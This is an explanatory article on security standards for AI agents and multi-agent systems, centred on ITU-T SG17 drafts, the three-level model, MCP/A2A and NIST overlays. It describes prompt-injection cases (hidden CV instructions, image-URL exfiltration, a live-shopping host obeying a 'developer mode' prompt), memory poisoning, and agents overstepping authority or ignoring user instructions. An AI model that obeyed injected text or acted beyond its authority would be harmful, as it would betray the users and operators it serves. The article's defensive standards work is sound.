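# Security standards for multi-agent AI at the technical, governance and ecosystem levels

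## Agents, security requirements and standards bodies

Security standards for multi-agent AI are agreed technical documents on how to build, supervise and connect AI agents so that they withstand attack and misuse. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to interpret a goal, plan, and act through tools or other agents on someone's behalf. Schlenoff, who holds a standardisation post in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, said in a keynote at an American National Standards Institute summit that no consensus standard for agents existed as of February 2026. Drafting has since picked up. By June 2026, ITU-T Study Group 17, the security group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had 25 texts on agents in preparation but had approved none of them, according to its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026).

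### The parts of an agent

ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) defines an agent as "an autonomous software entity that interprets goals, formulates intent, and executes actions", often by calling tools, programming interfaces or other agents, to achieve something for a user. A model drives the agent's behaviour, typically a large language model (LLM), which generates text by predicting one fragment, or "token", at a time. SG17 took the definition from the terms of reference that ITU drew up for a new focus group on trust and identity.

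The parts of the definition that matter most for security are the actions and the user. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools can suggest opening a document or sending an email, but the user has to carry out each step. The user is also a check on the model, even if an inattentive one. Once the software can send the email itself, it can act on a bad output directly, with the user's authority.

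ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, which covers SG17's 2025 workshop on AI security, describes an agent at its most basic as an LLM plus some code. For example, a hypothetical agent might pay a company's suppliers. The model reads an invoice and proposes a step, such as paying 4,000 euros into a certain account. The code turns the proposal into a call to the bank's interface, passes the reply back to the model, and repeats the cycle until nothing remains to pay. The mailbox, the ledger and the bank's interface are the agent's tools. Its memory is a store outside the model that carries information, such as each supplier's usual account number, from one step or day to the next.

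ITU's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* (2025), a draft SG17 standard for single agents, uses a similar division. It sorts threats and requirements by capability: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and action. For example, a forged invoice enters through perception. A false account number in memory does more lasting harm, because the agent uses it for every later payment. ITU lists this attack, called memory poisoning, among the main risks.

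ITU assigns judgement to the LLM and consistent rules to code, because an LLM can handle an invoice in an unfamiliar layout better than fixed rules can, and code applies a spending limit the same way every time. It also proposes that agents exchange secrets, authorisation tokens and encryption keys through code, so that no LLM has to process them. Most systems pass the model's tool calls straight to the tool, although some frameworks let developers run their own code first.

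Some unpredictability remains in any case, because an agent has to be free, at least part of the time, to choose its tools and the order in which it uses them. The workshop's discussions included a warning that making agents fully consistent would defeat the purpose of having them. Engineers can specify ordinary software step by step, but standards for agents have to rely more on limits, such as what the agent can access and when a person has to approve its actions.

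### Prompt injection

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text in an agent's input that makes it follow instructions its user did not give. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The LLM receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one text, with no built-in boundary between them.

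SQL injection is a similar problem, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Web developers solved it with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database cannot execute what a visitor types. David C doubts that LLMs will ever allow an equally complete fix, since the model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Special training and clear marking of outside content make attacks harder, but his main advice is to assume that some will succeed and to limit the agent's actions by means outside the model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

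### Agents that deal with other agents

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that exchange messages, share resources or affect each other's actions. Suppose a payments agent asks a freight company's agent whether a delivery has arrived. The reply becomes part of the payments agent's input, so an instruction hidden in the freight company's mail can reach the payments agent through the freight company's agent. The payments agent also needs to identify who is replying and on whose behalf. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the caller gets no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or internal plan, so the payments agent cannot get this information by inspecting them.

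SG17 has opened a separate draft for such calls, ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*. The threats in its summary include message interception, poisoned workflows and impersonation across organisational boundaries. The summary also criticises existing standards for concentrating on individual agents or isolated steps of a call. Some harm can occur without an attacker or even a message. In ITU's example, traffic-light agents and self-driving cars pursue conflicting goals and make congestion worse, though each may be working as its owner intended.

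Two open protocols have become common for these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an MCP server lists functions that the model can call, such as a search or a file read, along with data and prompt templates. MCP's main developer kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's own release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

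Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025, connects AI agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file listing its abilities, address and login method, which another agent reads to delegate a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and companies already use it in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. The foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and already hosted MCP, took over A2A in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) links the move to businesses' wish to avoid building every connection themselves.

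### From a wish to a requirement

A security requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or organisation must do to resist a named threat. "The agent must be safe to use" does not qualify. It names no threat, and two assessors could examine the same product and reach opposite verdicts in good faith. To repair it, the writer has to settle which component must act (the subject), against which attack (the threat), by what means (the measure) and how an outsider can verify the result (the test). For the payments agent, the outcome might read:

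> To prevent hidden text in an invoice from diverting money, the payment service shall refuse any transfer the agent requests to an account that is not on the operator's approved list. To test this, the assessor uses the agent's own credentials to request transfers to unlisted accounts. The service passes if it executes none of them.

This requirement applies to the payment service. If it were the seemingly more direct "The model shall ignore instructions in invoices", a tester could report only that the phrasings tried so far had failed, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, as David C points out about filters. The test above bypasses the model. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, and it gives the same result whichever LLM the operator uses.

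The requirement is narrow and does not protect against an inflated invoice from an approved supplier, or against an employee who adds a fraudulent account to the list. Catching inflated invoices takes a further technical requirement, perhaps a match against the original order, and protecting the list takes an organisational rule on who may change it.

### What binds, and whom

The example uses "shall" deliberately. In the drafting guide of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. KAN (2015), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, urges committees to choose the verb carefully, because a loose choice leaves users of a standard unsure what they have to do.

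In A2A, for example, an agent can send progress updates to a web address that its client has registered. According to Ghumare, the agent "must" include the credentials that the client supplied but only "should" refuse addresses inside private networks. Refusing them is a precaution against attackers reaching internal machines through the agent. On the usual reading of "should", a developer with a good reason to leave out this precaution can still claim conformity.

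Whether a document sets requirements depends on its type as much as on its verbs. The ITU's standardisation sector, ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations, which is confusing because a Recommendation may use "shall" throughout. ITU classes Recommendations as normative, meaning that they contain the provisions to which a product can conform. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of SG17's June meeting lists technical reports among the non-normative texts, and one such report (ITU, 2020) opens with a note that mandatory provisions are outside its scope.

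ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) is drafting its security requirements for single agents as a Recommendation, but its security evaluation methods for agents as a technical report. If both drafts keep their present form, developers will have SG17 requirements to meet but only informative SG17 guidance on how to check that they have met them.

Even a "shall" requirement in a standard is not binding by itself. A company that ignores a standard loses only the right to claim conformity with it. ITU explains that ITU-T Recommendations become mandatory only when countries adopt them in national law. A contract can have a similar effect between two parties, for instance when a bank buys agents only from suppliers that meet a given standard. iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO 17007* is a catalogue entry for guidance on writing documents against which others can assess conformity. The guidance's intended readers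 include regulators and purchasers who want to use standards in this way.

Telecommunications companies generally follow Recommendations without any legal duty to do so, partly because common standards let their networks interconnect. That incentive is probably weaker for security. An agent with poor defences can connect to its peers just as well as one with good defences, so security standards may need more help from law or procurement to be adopted than protocols do.

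Six bodies recur in this field:

- **ITU-T** brings governments and companies together to write Recommendations for telecommunications and related technology, with SG17 responsible for security.
- **ISO/IEC**, the joint work of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, produces international standards through national member bodies, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI.
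- **ETSI**, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, publishes TS 104 223, a set of baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems.
- **IETF**, the Internet Engineering Task Force, develops the technical protocols of the internet in working groups open to any individual.
- **NIST**, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes guidance and, with NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
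- **TC260**, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standardisation, drafts national standards.

On 11 July 2025, ITU's SG17 held a workshop, "Challenging the status quo of AI security", to guide future standards work on agents and multi-agent systems. According to ITU's published record, the workshop proposed starting with the single agent and setting requirements at three levels: technical (how developers build and run agents), governance (who makes decisions for agents and is accountable for them), and ecosystem (how agents with different owners come to trust one another).

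## The technical, governance and ecosystem levels

The three-level model came to ITU from industry. ITU credits its diagram of the model to a presentation by Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. Xiaofang Yang, who directs model data security at Ant Group, recommended almost the same scheme in a talk at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, where the workshop took place. She named the three parts technical, governance and ecology, according to AntTech's summary of the talk, *How Can We Build Trustworthy AI with Systemic Multi‑Agent Governance?* Later, in November 2025, Ant Group joined China Telecom and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in proposing an SG17 standard for multi-agent systems on user devices, according to ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.sr-taimas* (2025).

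### What each level contains

ITU's technical level covers security testing, hardening and defence from an agent's design to its retirement. Hardening means removing functions and access that the agent does not need and an attacker could exploit. The rule that a payment service must refuse unlisted accounts belongs to this level.

The governance level is based on human–machine collaboration, which means dividing decisions between people and agents according to risk. A payments agent might settle small invoices alone, while a finance manager approves the large ones and is accountable for them. ITU points to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as existing frameworks that standards writers could draw on.

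At the ecosystem level, ITU wants identity systems and decentralised trust mechanisms, so that a payments agent could check whom a freight company's agent represents without both companies having to join one central system.

### Two versions of the model

ITU describes the model in both the workshop's discussion points and its key takeaways, and the two versions differ. In the discussion points, ITU is tentative at first, writing that standards "should" consider the three levels and that there is "potential" to adopt human–machine collaboration. Later in the same list, it presents the scheme as a "three-pillar model" that multi-agent security standards already follow, although SG17 had not approved any such standard.

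Both passages in the discussion points also reflect the model's origin. They include proposals to align lifecycle security with China's rules on AI content and with Ant Group's own work on protecting agents while they run. For the ecosystem level, they list consensus mechanisms, which let several parties agree on a shared record without anyone in charge of it. The takeaways omit all of this, along with the NIST and ISO frameworks. This makes them vaguer but easier for an international body to use, since few countries would accept a standard that follows another country's content rules.

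The takeaways also put the levels in order, starting with governance. This level includes what ITU calls Enterprise AI Governance, a narrowed field in which people can write down concerns, use cases and requirements as general guidelines for industry. ITU says that from these "the technical level can correctly scope its standards". AntTech's summary of Yang's talk contains nothing similar, so the idea probably came from other people at the workshop.

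The discussion points list the levels as parallel headings, but the takeaways order them so that the technical level depends on the governance level. For the payments agent, a governance group would first establish that companies fear diverted payments and want a person to approve any payment above a certain sum. The technical group would then know to specify how the agent refuses payments to unlisted accounts and securely holds large payments until a person approves them. Without that guidance, engineers could standardise a detailed approval screen without knowing which payments should go to it.

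This order makes sense because a security requirement has to name a threat, and somebody has to decide which threats matter. But governance rules also depend on what the software can do. A company cannot require its staff to halt an agent within a minute if the software cannot stop partway through a task. Drafters will probably have to go back and forth between the two levels.

Enterprise governance also applies only within a single company. If a false reply from the freight company's agent causes the payments agent to lose money, neither company's internal rules can settle who bears the loss. The takeaways place identity and communication between companies at the ecosystem level, but they do not place decisions about who bears such a loss at any level.

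### Threat layers

Just before it introduces the levels, ITU divides the risks of multi-agent systems into three layers, which are easy to confuse with the levels:

- **Single-agent autonomy** covers agents that act too independently or without authority. ITU's example is an AI scheme that overreached in recovering welfare overpayments.
- **Tool connectivity** covers attacks through an agent's connections to tools and data. In a "dolphin attack", for instance, someone controls a voice assistant with sounds that people cannot hear. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make an agent display an image from a web address that contains stolen data. Loading the image sends the data to the attacker.
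- **Multi-agent collaboration** covers impostors and interference between agents, such as a hostile drone that poses as a member of a swarm, or an attacker who alters messages between factory robots so that they put speed before quality.

It is tempting to pair the single-agent layer with the technical level and the collaboration layer with the ecosystem level. But the layers sort threats by where they arise, and the levels sort requirements by what they regulate. One threat usually calls for requirements at several levels, as the payments agent shows:

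| Threat and its layer | Technical requirement | Governance requirement | Ecosystem requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays for something nobody ordered (single-agent autonomy) | The payment service holds any payment above a set limit | A named manager approves or rejects held payments | The bank checks each payment against the authority the company gave the agent |
| Hidden text in an invoice diverts a payment (tool connectivity) | The payment service refuses accounts that are not on the approved list | Two employees confirm every change to the list | Suppliers sign invoices in a format that any customer's software can check |
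| An impostor poses as the freight company's agent (multi-agent collaboration) | The agent's code discards messages without a valid signature | The head of purchasing decides which outside agents may supply delivery data | Freight agents carry credentials from an issuer that customers recognise |

Every cell has an entry. ITU's welfare example also fits the pattern. The threat is in the single-agent layer, but a rule on who reviews a debt notice before it goes out would probably have helped at least as much as better software.

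ITU used a similar grid in Recommendation X.805, a security architecture for telecommunications networks, which divides requirements by layer (infrastructure, services and applications) and by plane (management, control and end user). ITU (2005) numbered the nine combinations as modules and listed eight properties, such as authentication and confidentiality, to consider in them. It treated threats, such as disclosure or interruption, separately from the layers and planes. The three-level model has no such grid, and nothing in it prompts a committee to go through the threats one by one, so a committee on ecosystem requirements could deal thoroughly with impostors without ever considering invoices.

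### Stop buttons, audit logs and registers

Some security measures seem to belong to several levels. Committees can place most of them by writing the test for a measure before choosing its level. A requirement belongs to the technical level if an assessor has to examine how software behaves, to the governance level if the assessor has to examine people's duties and decisions, and to the ecosystem level if the assessor has to examine whether systems with different owners can rely on each other. A measure that needs several tests becomes several requirements, each placed separately.

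A stop button is mainly technical. To test it, an assessor presses it while a payments agent is working through a batch of invoices and checks that no further payments go out. Governance covers who may press the button and who must press it when something looks wrong, since the button could pass the test in a company where nobody has permission to use it. The ecosystem level applies only when work has already left the owner's systems. If the payments agent has asked a freight company's agent to rebook a delivery, a full stop requires the freight company to recognise and honour the cancellation.

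Audit logs are harder to assign to one level because ITU discusses them in two settings. It asks for an audit trail where people validate high-risk decisions, which suggests the governance level. In its notes on identity, it asks for every delegated action to be cryptographically traceable, which suggests the ecosystem level. Digital Watch's *Challenging the status quo of AI security* (2025) reports that Debora Comparin, an identity specialist, told a public session after the workshop that people need verifiable logs to trace an agent's bad decision to its source.

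A log must record events completely and in a form that nobody can secretly alter, which is a technical requirement regardless of who reads it. Other logging requirements belong to the governance or ecosystem level, depending on who relies on the log. A requirement that a company's own staff review entries each week belongs to the governance level. If the log will be used as evidence in a dispute with another company, both companies need to accept its format and signatures, so that requirement belongs to the ecosystem level.

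Whether a register of agents belongs to the governance or ecosystem level depends on who needs to consult it. A company's internal list of its agents belongs to governance because it serves the company's own managers. A public register belongs to the ecosystem level because outsiders can use it to look up an agent before dealing with it. ITU seems to have this use in mind when it recommends registration alongside agent cards. The owner's duty to correct an outdated entry is still a governance requirement, because an assessor would check whether someone at the company has that job.

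Splitting a measure in this way has a precedent in Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a model that divides computer networking into seven layers, from the physical cable up to the application. ITU's *Recommendation X.800*, which adds security to the model, allows designers to provide a security service in more than one layer but tells them to minimise the number of alternative ways to achieve it. It also sets out which services each layer may offer. The physical layer may offer only confidentiality, for instance, while the network and transport layers may also authenticate the parties. Agent standards could limit duplication too. If a technical standard and a governance standard set different time limits for the stop button, developers will not know which one to meet.

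### Yu's pyramid

Sounil Yu, founder of the security company Knostic, presented a different scheme at the workshop, a pyramid with data at the bottom, then information, knowledge and wisdom. Knostic's *Merging Mental Models Part 4* illustrates it with the weather. The number 32 is data, 32°F is information, "it's freezing" is knowledge, and the advice to wear a jacket is wisdom.

In *The Limits of Data Security in the Age of LLMs*, Yu argues that data, information and knowledge each need a different kind of protection. Companies protect data by controlling access to particular files and databases, and they protect information using labels and patterns, such as a "confidential" tag. LLMs work with knowledge, which Yu proposes protecting with need-to-know controls based on whether a particular person ought to learn a particular conclusion.

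An employee might ask the payments agent which law firms the company has paid recently and how much. Every figure comes from a ledger the agent is allowed to read, but together the payments might reveal that the company is about to buy a competitor. File permissions cannot prevent this, since no file contains the secret. The company could close the ledger to the agent, but then the agent could not do its job. Yu told the public session that this produces a "stupid LLM", because squeezing the bottom of his pyramid also squeezes the top.

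The pyramid separates access to a document from access to what someone could infer from many documents. The three-level model puts controls on both under the technical heading, so a committee using only that model could write good file permissions and overlook inference. Yu bases his argument on the pyramid and gives no measurements of how much low-level controls harm an LLM. He also has a commercial interest, as ITU lists Knostic's website as an example of automated need-to-know checks. The distinction still seems sound, but a requirement limiting what someone can infer is harder to test than one limiting file access, because the assessor has to judge what an answer reveals.

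The pyramid is too narrow to sort all security requirements because it suits leaks better than harmful actions. For example, an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice may have disclosed nothing, and the pyramid doesn't cover who should have approved the payment.

### An OSI-like model

Yu also proposed "an OSI model for AI", and SG17 has taken up the idea. The remit of its AI security group, set out in ITU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*, includes exploring an "OSI-like architectural model" with a security and trust control plane. In networking, a control plane is the part that determines where traffic should go, separate from the equipment that carries it. SG17 wants its version to authorise agents' actions according to context and human-defined objectives.

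OSI is valuable because its layers are independent. Under ITU (1994), designers must be able to change functions within one layer without affecting the others, and each layer may border only the layers directly above and below it. An email program therefore needs no changes when its user moves from a cable to a wireless connection.

The technical, governance and ecosystem levels are interdependent, unlike the layers of the OSI model, which were designed so that the standards for one could be revised without checking the others. If a company makes a governance decision to lower the sum above which a manager has to approve payments, the payment service has to enforce the new limit. The levels also have no top or bottom and no fixed boundary across which one provides a service to the next. A committee that revises the standards at one level will therefore have to check the standards at the other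 two.

An OSI-like model could divide the technical and ecosystem levels more finely. SG17's remit does not name the layers, but *Toward an OSI-Inspired Stack for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes seven, from physical infrastructure, through agent communication and coordination, to governance and trust. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a security reason for such detail. A filter that checks the format of a tool's replies cannot detect a malicious entry in an agent's memory. A developer who uses only that filter might satisfy a general technical requirement to "filter inputs" and still be open to attacks through the agent's memory.

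The control plane also separates doing something from deciding whether to allow it. The three-level model puts the payment limit, the manager's approval and the bank's check of the agent's authority at three different levels, although all of them decide whether the same payment goes ahead. A control plane would bring these decisions together. ITU warns that the OSI comparison works only to a certain degree, because multi-agent systems need a full model of trust, including ways for people to intervene, that networking did not need 40 years ago.

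The OSI-like model seems better for designing a system, while the three levels seem better for dividing up the work of writing standards. For example, a company's duty to name a responsible manager doesn't fit easily into a stack of software layers, but it clearly belongs at the governance level.

### The case for levels, and failures that cross them

According to ITU (1994), a reference model for networking helps committees coordinate their work and shows where existing standards fit and where new ones are needed. These benefits do not depend on the layers being independent, so they apply to the three levels too. The levels also match different kinds of expertise and checking. A laboratory can test whether a payment service refuses a transfer, but it takes an auditor to establish whether managers actually review what they approve.

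*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) also supports looking beyond the technical level. It argues that the risks of agents include failures of interaction and governance as well as failures of models and infrastructure. It proposes four layers, called core, connection, cognition and compliance. This suggests that ITU's division into three levels is not the only reasonable one, but compliance and connection clearly resemble two of those levels.

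Sorting ITU-T Study Group 17's 25 texts on agents by level reveals a gap in governance. Judging by their titles and summaries, roughly ten are mainly technical and roughly ten mainly concern identity and trust between agents. Most of the others combine the two, and one, on using multi-agent systems to find software vulnerabilities, fits no level. None is mainly about which decisions people should keep or who should review an agent's actions. The closest is a planned "accountability manifest", but it is a technical measure that uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its operator's declared intentions. *Toward an OSI-Inspired Stack for Agentic AI* found a similar imbalance across the field, with governance "almost entirely absent".

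This division of labour may be sensible, because other bodies already write governance standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. But the workshop's takeaways propose that governance should set the scope of technical standards. If it does, the scope of the technical standards SG17 is now drafting depends largely on work done elsewhere.

The main objection to dividing standards into levels is that real failures cross them. In prompt injection, for example, a piece of text turns into an action under the user's authority. SG17 observes, in the summary of a planned report on the agent framework OpenClaw, that tool-using agents break the usual assumptions "separating content, execution, identity and authorization". If attackers ignore these boundaries, standards organised around them could give a false sense of security.

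One answer is defence in depth, which places separate protections at every layer so that a breach of one does not defeat the rest. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies it to an agent that monitors computer networks, using a seven-layer threat model called MAESTRO, and argues that protections matched to each layer make the system tolerant of attacks within and across layers. This works if some layer checks for what has gone wrong. Suppose a hidden instruction in the freight company's mail causes its agent to report that goods have arrived when they have not. The payments agent then pays the supplier for goods the company never received. The payment meets the requirements at every level, because the freight agent's credential is genuine, the supplier's account is on the approved list and the sum is too small to need a manager's approval.

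The missing check is a simple comparison with the warehouse's own records. It would fit well at the technical level, but whoever writes the standard would have to know that an ecosystem credential verifies only who sent a message, not whether the message is true. X.800 addresses this kind of problem in networking. Where one layer depends on protection from a lower one, it calls for the layers in between to be built so that they cannot practicably undermine that protection. A modest equivalent for agents would be for each standard to list the guarantees it relies on from standards at the other levels.

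## Why begin with the single agent

ITU's two versions of the three-level model also word the starting point differently. In the discussion points, ITU writes that security standards for multi-agent systems "should start with single agent". In the takeaways, ITU changes this to "single-agent governance", which could mean that committees should decide who oversees an agent before they decide how developers secure it. SG17's work fits the wording in the discussion points better, since its earliest draft on agents is technical.

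Under either wording, the claim is that standards bodies should write security requirements for one agent before they write requirements for several. The claim is only about the order of writing and does not imply that a system is secure once every agent in it meets the requirements, which is often false. A committee could still start the next standard before finishing the first. The same takeaway recommends "early consideration of unforeseen agent interactions", so drafters would note problems between agents from the start and write requirements to address those problems later.

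### Four premises and their objections

ITU recommends this order without arguing for it. The best case for it has four premises:

1. Every multi-agent system contains single agents.
2. A compromised agent can harm the agents it deals with.
3. A single agent has an identifiable owner and a boundary that an assessor can test.
4. Later standards can cite the requirements for a single agent instead of repeating them.

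Every multi-agent system contains single agents, so requirements for one agent are useful in all of them. These requirements also address many of the known threats. ITU lists seven security risks for agents, including memory poisoning, misuse of tools and remote execution of attackers' code, and all seven can affect an agent that deals only with people and tools. Even impersonation may involve a person posing as the agent's user. Two of ITU's three examples of unforeseen harm also need only one agent. In one, a smart-home agent turns off the refrigerator to save energy and ignores the food inside. In the other, a companion agent gets candy for a user against parental instructions.

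However, a requirement that suits a lone agent can be wrong for an agent in a group. Suppose a standard requires a payments agent to accept instructions only from its logged-in user. This works until the company adds a purchasing agent that needs to delegate payments, which the requirement forbids. The wording "only from parties that its owner has authorised" would work in both cases. The problem comes more from careless drafting than from starting with the single agent, but it is a good reason to think about interactions early.

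The harm that a compromised agent can do to other agents depends on its position in the system. In a public session that Digital Watch transcribed, Babak Hodjat of Cognizant, an IT services company with 350,000 employees, described a system in which one agent represents the whole company. When an employee tells this agent that they are getting married, it consults other agents to find out which departments need to act. If an attacker controlled the company-wide agent, the other agents would receive the attacker's requests from a trusted source.

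A single-agent standard can protect against other compromised agents, provided its drafters count them among the threats. If some attacks will always succeed, as David C advises developers to assume, it may be better to limit what a compromised agent can do to others than to keep hardening each agent. That could be a reason to set requirements on the connections between agents, but many of these limits can be written as requirements on one agent. For example, a payroll agent could be required to check the employee's own access rights before it releases salary data, whichever agent forwards the request. An assessor could test this with a simulated front agent that sends hostile requests.

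Owners and boundaries matter because someone has to meet a requirement and an assessor has to know what to test. One company runs the payments agent, and an assessor can list the agent's model, code, tools and memory. In Hodjat's example, divisions keep adding agents, so a test of the whole system may be out of date within days.

Single agents can have blurred boundaries too. Ant Group's Yang told the session that anyone can build an agent on Alipay's T-box platform in a few minutes by dragging and dropping components. If that agent fails, the fault may lie with the person who assembled it, the platform or the supplier of a component. ITU's *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* (2026), a newer SG17 draft known as X.aaia-sec, covers agents that call on new skills and alter their own long-term memory as they run. An agent of this kind may differ a month later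 from the one the assessor tested. Groups of agents differ from single agents only in degree, but the difference is large. The operator of a single agent can at least declare its components on a given date and name someone responsible for them. For a group of agents with different owners, there may be nobody who can do either.

ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) already reuses material across its drafts, which supports the premise about citation. According to SG17, a draft on agents' data adopts the single-agent draft's four capabilities, from perception to action, and adds the external environment and groups of agents. ITU's *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*, a planned technical report, also describes agents by such capabilities. The single-agent draft can itself build on X.2211, a more general Recommendation on security requirements for all kinds of AI systems, which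 SG17 put forward for final approval in June 2026.

But a standard that cites another also takes on its gaps and delays. In the summary of X.aaia-sec, ITU argues that protecting "planning + memory + execution + model input/output" is no longer enough for autonomous agents. It wants to extend protection to the agent's control plane, running environment, skills and ability to change itself. If the single-agent draft leaves these out, every standard that relies on it alone will have the same gap.

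These objections count against perfecting a single-agent standard in isolation, because its drafters would find out too late which requirements fail in a group of agents. They are not reasons to start with the whole system instead.

### Requirements for a live-shopping host

Yang gave the session an example of a single-agent failure. Some live-shopping streams in China use an AI host to present products and chat with viewers. According to Digital Watch, viewers could tell the host to switch to "developer mode" and meow like a cat 100 times, and it would comply. This is prompt injection, because the host works for the seller but followed instructions from the audience. Yang recommended thorough testing and safeguards that block hostile inputs during the stream. She gave no figures on how often such attacks succeed or how well the safeguards work.

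Applying the four capabilities in SG17's single-agent draft, X.S-AIA, to this incident might produce the following requirements. The wording is illustrative and does not come from the draft.

| Capability | Threat | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | A viewer's comment imitates an instruction from the seller | The host's code shall place viewers' comments only in the part of the model's input marked as coming from viewers | The assessor posts comments that copy the format of the seller's instructions, then inspects the model's input. The host passes if every comment is in the viewers' part |
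| Planning | A viewer's request keeps the host away from its products | The scheduling code shall start each product on the seller's running order at the set time, whatever the model proposes | The assessor replaces the model with a program that always proposes to keep chatting. The host passes if every product starts on time |
| Memory | A viewer plants a false discount, which the host repeats to later viewers | The memory store shall accept changes to prices and product facts only from the seller's account | The assessor uses the host's own credentials to attempt changes. The store passes if it refuses all of them |
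| Action | A viewer persuades the host to issue a voucher that the seller never approved | The shop's system shall refuse any voucher that is not on the seller's list | The assessor uses the host's credentials to request unlisted vouchers. The system passes if it issues none |

The requirements for planning, memory and action would protect the seller even if a viewer had full control of the model. The perception requirement is weaker. It ensures that the code labels each comment correctly, but the model may still obey the comment.

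Together, the four requirements would have shortened Yang's incident but not prevented it. The scheduling code would have moved the host on to the next product, but the host could have meowed until then. A rule against changing the host's settings might not have helped either, because "developer mode" was probably not a real setting and the model may have just responded as if it were. The seller could add a filter that cuts off repeated sounds, but a viewer could then ask for an insult or a false claim about a rival's product.

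Whether a sentence fits the host's role depends on its meaning, so no fixed rule can decide every case. A standard could require a filter based on another model, but an assessor could only measure how often the filter works. X.S-AIA can therefore set strict requirements for prices and vouchers, where code can enforce a list, but for speech it may have to set only a target success rate.

The example also shows how the four capabilities can serve as a checklist. A committee that started from only the meowing would probably write a rule about speech. If it also went through planning and memory, it would find the false discount, which could cost the seller more than an embarrassing broadcast.

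### The order in SG17's drafts

SG17 had started with the single agent before the workshop recommended it. X.S-AIA appears to have originated in ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2025), which China Mobile, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the phone maker vivo submitted in March 2025. ITU registered the draft on 17 April, with the equipment maker ZTE as a fourth supporter. The workshop's advice came three months later and partly described work already under way, so SG17's choice is not evidence that the advice persuaded anyone.

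A draft of security requirements for multi-agent systems followed X.S-AIA by about eight months. After the workshop, ITU planned to discuss new work on AI security at SG17's December 2025 meeting. At that meeting, SG17 took up the proposal from Ant Group and its two partners. SG17 prepared its own version, ITU's *Proposal for new work item X.sr-taimas* (2025), and added the draft to its programme, according to ITU's meeting summary.

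X.sr-taimas covers "terminal-based" systems, meaning agents on users' devices, such as phones. These systems may be a convenient first step beyond the single agent. The agents on a phone may come from several companies, but they usually serve the same person, which avoids some of the disputes that arise when agents represent opposing parties.

Even so, the draft will probably need requirements that do not fit easily under X.S-AIA's four capabilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of Ant Group's partners in the proposal, worked with an authentication alliance and more than twenty companies to develop Agent Security Link, a protocol meant to complement MCP and A2A. In announcing it, CAICT named three problems with agents working together that the new requirements might address: agents cannot easily verify their partners or protect their messages,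 the user's intent can change as it passes from one party to another, and authority becomes hard to trace through several levels of delegation. A developer could secure an agent's planning and memory without solving any of these.

SG17 started its drafts in the recommended order but will not finish them in that order. ITU's *1st Revised baseline text for X.S-AIA* (2026) dates from May 2026, when work on X.sr-taimas had already begun, and ITU does not expect to complete X.S-AIA until March 2027. Until then, SG17 has no approved single-agent standard to cite in X.sr-taimas. In June 2026, SG17 also opened X.aaia-sec, which also covers individual agents and is due in late 2028. Work on single agents is therefore likely to continue long after the first multi-agent requirements are in draft.

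The sequence may also be partly accidental. Different groups of members proposed X.S-AIA and X.sr-taimas, so the dates may depend more on when each group was ready to submit a text than on any plan by SG17.

### NIST's overlays and the IETF's interaction patterns

NIST also separates single agents from multi-agent systems, but it has not put single agents first. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already apply to their ordinary computer systems. NIST is writing "control overlays" to adapt the catalogue to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance, tailored from a standard baseline. For instance, an overlay for agents might take a general control on user accounts and specify that every agent needs its own account. The overlays are voluntary.

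NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS, 2025) lists five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for AI developers. NIST called the project COSAiS until October 2026, when it changed the name because an executive order had told US departments and agencies to replace the term "AI".

The August 2025 concept paper introduced these use cases, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the single-agent and multi-agent ones in almost the same words. Both concern systems that make decisions and pursue complex goals with limited human supervision. The multi-agent description adds only that several agents work "in concert" and "coordinate actions". If the overlays keep to these descriptions, the multi-agent overlay could consist largely of the single-agent one plus controls on coordination. The concept paper,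 as quoted by Digital Health Insights, allows for this because organisations can use overlays "individually or in combination".

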